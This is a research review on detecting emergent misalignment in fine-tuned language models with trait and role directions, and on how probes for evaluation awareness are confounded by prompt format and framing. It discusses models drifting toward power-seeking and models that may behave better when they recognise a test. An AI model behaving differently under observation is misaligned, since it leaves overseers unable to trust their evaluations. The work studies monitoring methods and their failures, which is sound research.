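In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used fixed directions to track four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters during fine-tuning. They extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence from each original model. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model being fine-tuned and projected the change in its mean activation onto all seven directions.

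The seven scores mostly moved together. Across runs on four datasets, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the scores. Models moved along it toward lower harmlessness, lower helpfulness, and higher power-seeking.

The directions overlap, which could have created this axis. Nghiem and colleagues therefore whitened the seven coordinates to remove the effect of the overlap, and the main axis still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. When they analyzed the shifts without projecting them onto any trait, one axis accounted for 37% to 78% of the variance, although four datasets per model allow only a few independent axes. Overlap alone probably doesn't explain why the scores move together, but shared drift could, as in the earlier example with orthogonal directions.

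The benign training runs suggest shared drift. In Llama and Gemma, training on math problems moved the scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Researchers who used only the fixed harmlessness direction would conclude that math training had made these models somewhat less harmless.

Nghiem and colleagues compared drift with behavior more directly by fine-tuning each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers produced 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. But misaligned answers made up at most 0.46% of the output after training on harmless answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on dangerous ones.

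The pattern across all seven scores was more informative than the amount of drift. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model on runs from the four datasets, then tested it on runs from three new datasets. The predictors missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251. An evil persona vector alone missed 8 and raised 64 false alarms. Seven directions for concepts such as humor and formality missed 37% of the misaligned checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered.

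This accuracy depends on learning what each pattern means in a particular model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the same kind of predictor to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibration, the predictor missed every misaligned checkpoint. Recalibration reduced the misses to 16.4%, but it did not restore reliable detection when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned. The researchers also caution that the seven directions work as a joint coordinate system, not as separate measures of behavior. A rise along the sycophancy direction may help predict misalignment, but it does not show that the variant flatters users.

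### Role vectors before and after fine-tuning

An exploratory project from 2026 extracted its vectors again after fine-tuning, but for roles instead of traits. A role vector is the model's mean activation while it plays a particular character. For each model family, the researchers computed 48 to 200 role vectors in the original model and in variants with emergent misalignment. The roles included the assistant and the model's default state, with no role assigned. The controls were two other fine-tuned variants, one that stayed aligned and coherent and one that became incoherent but not misaligned.

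The researchers wanted to distinguish two ways narrow training could cause broad misalignment. In persona corruption, every role becomes worse. In role miscasting, the model takes on a bad role where it would previously have acted as the assistant. In the toy table, corruption resembles the variant where everything shifts, and miscasting resembles the one where only the default shifts.

A single average shift accounted for most of the movement in the role vectors, compared with about 1% if the roles had moved in random directions, and no role moved against the average. This common shift alone does not show that the roles have become worse, because the control that stayed aligned showed one too. Gröger and colleagues' test of a random adapter suggests that almost any change to the weights may produce a common shift.

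If fine-tuning shifts every role's activations by the same vector, the shift cancels out of any direction computed as a difference between roles, so re-extraction would give the same direction as before. If the original direction is kept fixed instead, every role's score would change by the same amount.

The role vectors did not all move by exactly the same amount. After the researchers removed the common shift, the largest component accounted for 17% to 54% of what was left, compared with 1% to 3% expected by chance. The assistant axis, which Lu and colleagues define as the default assistant's activation minus the average of the other roles, also rotated. It rotated least in the aligned control, but as much in the incoherent control as in the misaligned variants. A large rotation can therefore reflect damage from fine-tuning rather than misalignment.

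To look for miscasting, the researchers measured how far each role moved along the original assistant axis, then subtracted the movement of the typical role. In every family, the misalignment rate was higher in variants whose assistant role had moved farther from the assistant end than other roles had. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar result using SAE latents. The latent whose activation fell most in misaligned models, compared with control models, was strongly active at the start of assistant responses. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1%.

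The link between the assistant's movement and misalignment is uncertain because each family had only three to five variants. Three variants would match the predicted order by chance one time in six, and five would do so one time in 120. Only the Qwen family had enough variants for a meaningful test. The pattern held when the researchers used random halves of the roles, but that only tests whether it depends on the choice of roles. They also correlated a broad set of geometric measures with misalignment at five depths in the network, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

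Even a reliable link would not show that miscasting causes misalignment. The harmful training examples are answers from the default assistant, so training may move that role more than the others because it acts on that role directly. Stronger training would then both move the role further and increase misalignment.

Steering by subtracting the common shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen variants but not in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned activations. Subtracting the average change partly undoes the training, whatever the model learned, so the success in Qwen does not establish the mechanism. Subtracting the extra movement of the default role also reduced misalignment, but less effectively.

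The common shift clearly tilted toward the "evil" role only in Qwen. Measuring malice with a fixed evil direction might therefore detect emergent misalignment in Qwen and miss it in the other models. The Gemma variant was the only one whose training had updated all the weights, so its result could reflect the training method as much as the model family.

### Traces of the training topic

A direction can stay in place and still give a misleading score if fine-tuning leaves a trace of the training data's subject matter in the activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such traces in 33 variants of seven models. They computed the average difference in activations between each variant and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They then translated this difference into related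 words and used it for steering.

In a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the difference to this model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead. They also gave these results to a second language model and had it work out what each variant had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the variants after at most five test prompts. Without the activation results, it succeeded for 39% with 50 prompts.

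The trace that a fine-tuning topic leaves in a model's activations can look like a trait change if the trait direction came from texts on the same topic. Suppose a laboratory builds a risk-seeking direction from answers about gambling and investment, then fine-tunes a model on cautious financial advice. If the finance trace has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the direction, it adds 2 points to the risk-seeking score, even on text unrelated to finance. A real fall of 1 point in risk-seeking would then appear as a rise of 1. If the laboratory's power-seeking direction also came from stories about wealth, the two scores would rise together across variants with different amounts of financial training.

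Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. The training examples all share some content, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing that content all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the variant's activations along the trace with the original model's values. This made predictions on the training data worse in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary web text in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma.

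This explanation supports the earlier suggestion that neutral prompts can reveal a trait if every training answer expresses it. But Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad chat training, so a direction that tracks a trait well in narrowly trained variants may track it poorly in an ordinary chat model.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added different amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 80,000 the steered answers resembled the training data about as little as unsteered ones did. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama. So if mixing lowers a variant's trait score, the laboratory must check whether the behavior has weakened too.

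Training on matched answers controls for the topic more directly. A laboratory could fine-tune one variant on flattering answers and another on plain answers to the same questions, as Nghiem and colleagues did with dangerous and harmless advice. Subtracting one fine-tuning shift from the other would cancel most of the shared topic and drift. The laboratory could then project this difference onto malice directions extracted from the original model and from each variant. Using each direction on both variants avoids comparing scores measured along different directions. If all three directions show a rise in malice, neither the topic nor a rotated direction is likely to explain it.

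## Whether prompt format returns through the probe

Extracting the malice direction separately from the original model and each variant guards against the possibility that the direction rotated during fine-tuning, but a laboratory would normally use the same prompts each time. If the format of those prompts adds a component to the direction, every extracted version will contain it. Activations seemed attractive because they avoid the effects of question wording and answer options, but that advantage could disappear if the wording of the extraction prompts affects the direction.

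### Stability when the wording changes

Ma and colleagues compared activation scores with questionnaires directly. They use the relative position described earlier, which places a model's activation under a neutral prompt between its means under prompts that discourage the trait (0) and promote it (1). A judge scores the answers written under the two extreme prompts, and the trait score is

low score + position × (high score − low score)

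If the judge gives 20 and 90 and the position is 0.6, the trait score is 62.

The researchers measured the Big Five in three models, using ten versions of the prompts for each method. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the scores had these standard deviations across the ten versions:

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.40 | 3.74 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
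| Conscientiousness | 7.20 | 5.31 | 2.53 | 0.73 |
| Extraversion | 10.50 | 12.76 | 15.31 | 2.49 |
| Agreeableness | 5.90 | 4.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | 18.10 | 8.98 | 2.88 | 0.83 |

Activation scores varied least across prompt versions for every trait in every model. But the ten questionnaire versions reworded the same items, while the versions for activations and judged answers used different open questions about the same trait, so it is fairer to compare those two methods. Activations were about six times as stable as judged answers for extraversion but no more stable for agreeableness.

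A method can give stable scores that are wrong. Llama 3 8B scored 12.1 on neuroticism from judged answers and 32.1 from activations, with standard deviations of only 3.1 and 1.1. On extraversion, Qwen scored well above Llama from judged answers (58.8 to 39.3) but below it from activations and on both questionnaires. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would have no variation at all, so low variation is useful only if the real differences between models are larger. Ma and colleagues claim only that their method reduces variance, and they acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores.

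All ten versions of the activation method also share a general format, an instruction for or against the trait followed by an open question. We therefore can't infer from stability under rewording what would happen if the format changed.

### Ordinary requests rewritten as test questions

The best evidence on format comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better on it than with real users. Researchers look for evaluation awareness with the same kinds of directions they use for personality traits, though it is not one itself.

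In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such directions in Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use) with an AUROC of 0.816. Classifiers based on prompt length and on special characters reached 0.584 and 0.598, and a random direction reached 0.517. The researchers concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. They also noticed that the prompts it labeled as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements, and that it labeled some real users' math questions as tests.

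Test prompts are usually multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and deployment prompts are usually chat messages, so a probe can tell them apart by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format by varying it separately from context. Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ordinary chat requests as benchmark items, and used opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues as test prompts in a casual format.

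A standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and chat requests, learned the format. A second probe trained on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe called "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
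| Opening lines from benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat requests, so length doesn't explain the standard probe's errors. Formal language doesn't explain them either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when she rewrote them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. Some early rewrites contained answers by mistake, and removing them raised the error rate from 55–70% to 94–95%. The results were similar from layer 8 to layer 31.

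The second probe shows that the activations contain something besides format that separates the groups, but it may not be evaluation awareness. Devbunova tested the probe on new prompts from the same four sources, so the probe could have learned to recognize the sources. It classified all the opening lines of everyday dialogues as evaluation, although such lines give little sign of a test. It classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers use both to test models. The experiment covers one model and only linear probes.

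A trait direction could have the same problem. If most of the methodical answers used to build it are numbered lists and most of the careless ones are paragraphs, a variant that has only learned to write lists will score as more methodical. Using the same proportion of lists in both sets would remove that error, but not errors from other differences between the texts.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

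Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text identical and changed only the accompanying description of the situation (the framing). One evaluation framing described a trial in which an oversight team watches for misconduct. The deployment framings included a private chat and an agent partway through a job. Pairing each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings gave 36 directions for each of ten models.

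Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Checking a direction by splitting the tasks in half would therefore show almost perfect agreement and miss the effect of the framing. That effect was not simply due to the number of words in the framing, because reading only the last token gave a similar cosine of 0.35 across framings.

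The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part they all share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If these shares are additive, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.67 when they share an evaluation framing, 0.59 when they share a deployment framing and 0.27 when they share neither. Each direction shares its evaluation framing with five of the other 35, its deployment framing with another five and neither with the remaining 25, which gives an average of 0.375 and matches the measured value. Two laboratories that write their prompts independently would share neither framing, so they should expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

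Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in meaning rather than wording. A leaderboard test and a monitored safety trial are both evaluations, but a model could reasonably represent them differently, just as it represents praise and agreement differently. Noël also designed the framings to vary, so they are not a sample of what researchers usually write. But a laboratory that picks one framing will report the result as "evaluation awareness".

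The choice of framing can also reverse a conclusion. Noël scored how well each direction separated a standard set of test and deployment prompts, then correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen 2.5 models. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. One evaluation framing gave +0.94 when contrasted with the agent framing and −0.82 with the private chat. Two earlier studies found opposite relations between model size and evaluation awareness, and both results fall within this range.

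A correlation based on four models is normally very noisy. But when Noël split the scoring prompts in half and fitted the trend with size separately in each half, the two sets of 36 slopes correlated at 0.87 after adjustment for the smaller samples. The slope therefore depends mostly on the framing and only a little on which test items a researcher uses.

### Separating the model from the prompt

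Noël analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how much a measurement depends on the way someone takes it. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = average + model + framing + item + (model × framing) + (model × item) + remainder

The model term is a difference between models that persists under every framing and every test item. The framing term raises or lowers all models equally. The model × framing term, called an interaction, is the part of a model's response that is specific to one framing. Invented scores for three models show the difference:

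| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 |
| Model C | 75 | 55 |

Model A scores 10 points above model B under either framing, so the choice of framing doesn't affect how those two compare. Model C ranks highest under framing 1 and lowest under framing 2, so its rank depends more on the framing than on the model.

The next step is to estimate the variance of each term. Let M be the variance between models, F the variance of the model × framing term, I the variance of the model × item term and R the variance of the remainder. With k framings and n sets of items, the generalizability coefficient is

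M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/kn)

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which applies the same theory to models' preferences, describes such a coefficient as the proportion of variance that a new sample of instruments would reproduce. The formula omits the framing term because raising every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking.

Differences among the four Qwen models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. With one framing and one set of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that F is about 47 times M, since 1/(1 + 47) is about 0.021. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, but most published work uses many items with one framing.

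Small details of the procedure also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit one published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. In the analysis that included these versions, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

The model share may be 0.8% because the four Qwen models are similar. After averaging over framings, their scores differed by only 0.023 on the AUROC scale. If four people have the same temperature, nearly all the variation in their readings will come from the thermometers. The low share therefore doesn't mean that the activations contain almost no information about evaluation, but a laboratory still couldn't use a single framing to rank the models.

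### The estimate of nine framings

Noël estimates that a laboratory would need about nine framings to reach a reliability coefficient of 0.80, a common standard. This assumes that the true spread between models is 0.102, the same as the spread in their published scores. The spread that remained after averaging over framings was less than a quarter of that.

With the measured differences, adding framings alone is not enough, because the coefficient can't rise above 0.541 without more items. Even with unlimited items, the formula would require about 190 pairs of framings (47 divided by 0.25). These calculations treat the 36 pairs as independent, although they come from only 12 framings. Noël shows that this is too optimistic. The coefficient for all 36 pairs is 0.629 if they are treated as independent, but 0.257 if the analysis accounts for the shared framings.

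Four models are also too few for a precise estimate of how much models differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of five models, using different benchmarks and different software around the model, and its estimate was very uncertain. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0, which would make the measure useless, to 0.879, which would make it very good.

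Noël repeated the analysis in two more model families:

| Family | Models | Model's share of variance | Coefficient with one framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The Qwen 2.5 coefficient differs slightly from the 0.018 above because Noël recalculated it to match the other two. In every family, the model × framing variance was larger than the variance between models. That pattern is fairly convincing, but the 0.8% and the estimate of nine framings shouldn't be treated as general constants. In OLMo-2, the measured differences between models were large enough that ten framings would reach 0.80 without the generous assumption.

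### What shuffled labels can rule out

A probe can also score well because the test and deployment prompts differ in ways unrelated to evaluation. On the 400 prompts Noël used for scoring, a classifier that used only which words appeared reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while words such as "write" and "message" indicated a real request. Nguyen and colleagues used prompts from the same collection. Their checks on length and special characters couldn't detect this problem, because vocabulary separates the two groups far better than either feature does. Unlike the probes, the word classifier was trained on the correct labels, so its success shows only that vocabulary could explain the probes' scores.

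A shuffled-label control estimates how well a meaningless direction would score. Noël applied it to directions from one of the earlier studies. Each direction is the difference between activations for two opposite answers, averaged over 204 questions. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference before averaging, which removes any consistent meaning, and scored the new direction the same way as the original. The scoring procedure picks the layer with the best separation and ignores which group scores higher, so even a meaningless direction will usually do better than chance.

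The shuffled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores for four Qwen models. The earlier study's code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which one had produced the results. No model scored at least two standard deviations above its shuffled control with both formats. One did with the first format, and two others did with the second.

Noël also ran the control on refusal, the only other concept in the study. The real direction beat the shuffled ones by two standard deviations in only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept. Refusal directions separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, which leaves them little room to beat a control. Noël used refusal only for this comparison, so the results on framing come from evaluation awareness alone.

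A probe that has learned only format can still beat a shuffled control, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both the concept and anything that accompanies it. Devbunova's standard probe had learned the format, yet it would almost certainly have beaten a shuffled control on ordinary benchmark questions and chat requests. A laboratory therefore needs shuffled labels to check that a direction contains something related to the label, and a design that varies format separately from the concept to find out what that is.

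The same control could help test whether traits are linked. A laboratory could shuffle the labels on its sycophantic and plain answers, do the same for malice, rebuild both directions and project all its variants onto them. Repeating this many times would show how strongly projections onto meaningless directions usually correlate. If the real correlation is no stronger, drift or some other general change in the variants is enough to explain it.

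### Formats that cancel and formats that don't

Comparing variants of one model avoids some of these problems, because the laboratory can use the same direction and prompts throughout. Suppose a model's malice score is 5, of which 2 points reflect malice and 3 reflect the prompt format. If fine-tuning raises the malice part to 3 and leaves the format part unchanged, the score rises to 6. Subtracting the original score gives the correct increase of 1.

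Suppose instead that the variant was trained on casual chat and now responds less to the format, which adds only 1 point. Its score is 3 + 1 = 4, so the laboratory sees a fall of 1 although malice has risen by 1. Subtraction removes a format effect that is the same in every variant, but not the part that differs between variants (the model × framing interaction). If the format also contributes to the sycophancy score, the malice and sycophancy scores will fall together in the variants that respond less to it.

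The interaction should be smaller among variants of one model than among models of different sizes, because the variants have much more in common. But the real differences in a trait may be smaller too, so the coefficient could be higher or lower than Noël's.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, offer some evidence on how directions behave when the prompts stay fixed. They extracted an evaluation direction at several training stages of Olmo 3 7B and 32B, using the same 16 pairs of prompts each time. After the first stage of fine-tuning, directions from different stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. Their cosines with the base model's direction were much lower: 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. Later training therefore hardly changed how the models represented the contrast between these prompts.

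The directions could agree this closely without representing evaluation awareness. The prompts contrast talking to "a real user" with talking to "an AI evaluator", and a model that still processes those words the same way will give the same direction. Noël found equally high agreement within a single framing. A cosine of 0.998 also still corresponds to a rotation of 3.6 degrees, so the earlier caution about scoring each variant along its own direction applies here too.

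Steering shows that this direction is at least related to evaluation. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four models toward the evaluation end, a judge's scores for statements about being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. But a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might make a model mention evaluators even if it doesn't measure whether the model normally recognizes tests. Without steering, a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlations stayed below 0.19, and in four of six models they were lower than those for random directions.

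### Trait vectors from a shared template

Using the same prompts for several traits keeps differences in question subject from affecting the vectors, but the vectors may overlap because they share a template. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) builds persona vectors from five fixed templates and twelve fixed questions, and changes only the description of the trait. The model writes one answer to each prompt, for a total of 120, and no judge filters them. Chen and colleagues' original method generates new prompts and questions for every trait.

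Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean removes whatever the template adds to both, but not an effect that appears on only one side. The positive prompts might lead the model to play an exaggerated character, which would add the same shift away from the ordinary assistant to every trait vector. The cosine between two otherwise unrelated vectors would then equal the share of their squared length that comes from this shift, as with the theatrical style in the earlier example.

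Noël's results suggest an upper limit on this effect. Framing-specific parts made up about 71% of the variance in the evaluation directions. If two unrelated traits shared all of that, their cosine would be 0.71. The real figure should be lower, because much of the framing-specific part concerns particular kinds of test and would not appear in a malice vector. Still, the possible overlap is as large as many that researchers have interpreted as links between traits.

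No one appears to have applied Noël's full design to persona vectors, though several projects have varied part of the method. Geng and colleagues compared prompts that named only a trait with prompts that also named a character, and both kinds produced maps that resembled human ratings. These maps describe how traits relate to each other, so the resemblance doesn't show that both kinds of prompt give the same direction for any one trait. *PERSONA* varied which language model wrote the contrasting prompts and found that prompts from larger models gave vectors that steered Llama 3 8B only slightly better. Two vectors can both steer well even when their directions match poorly, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the vectors agree.

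Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the format more directly. They built vectors for evil in the OLMo-3 base model from three kinds of text: descriptions of what a character would do, dialogue and narration. They then used each vector to steer the model in all three formats. The table gives the increase in the evil score, out of 100:

| Format used to build the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
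|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every vector worked in the other formats, although the effect of the dialogue vector on narration was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The narration vector worked better on dialogue than the dialogue vector did. The vectors therefore represent more than the format of the texts used to derive them. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the test format, so measuring malice only in dialogue could give quite a different result from measuring it in stories.

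For a full test, a laboratory could write six sets of prompts that encourage sycophancy and six that discourage it, then use the same templates to write prompts for malice. Pairing each encouraging set with each discouraging set, while keeping the questions constant, would give 36 directions per trait. The laboratory would project several dozen variants of one model onto all of these directions and estimate how much of the variance in each trait's scores comes from the variant, the framing and their interaction. It would then correlate sycophancy and malice scores twice, first using directions built from the same templates and then using directions with no template in common. If the correlation is much lower without common templates, the shared templates created part of the apparent link.
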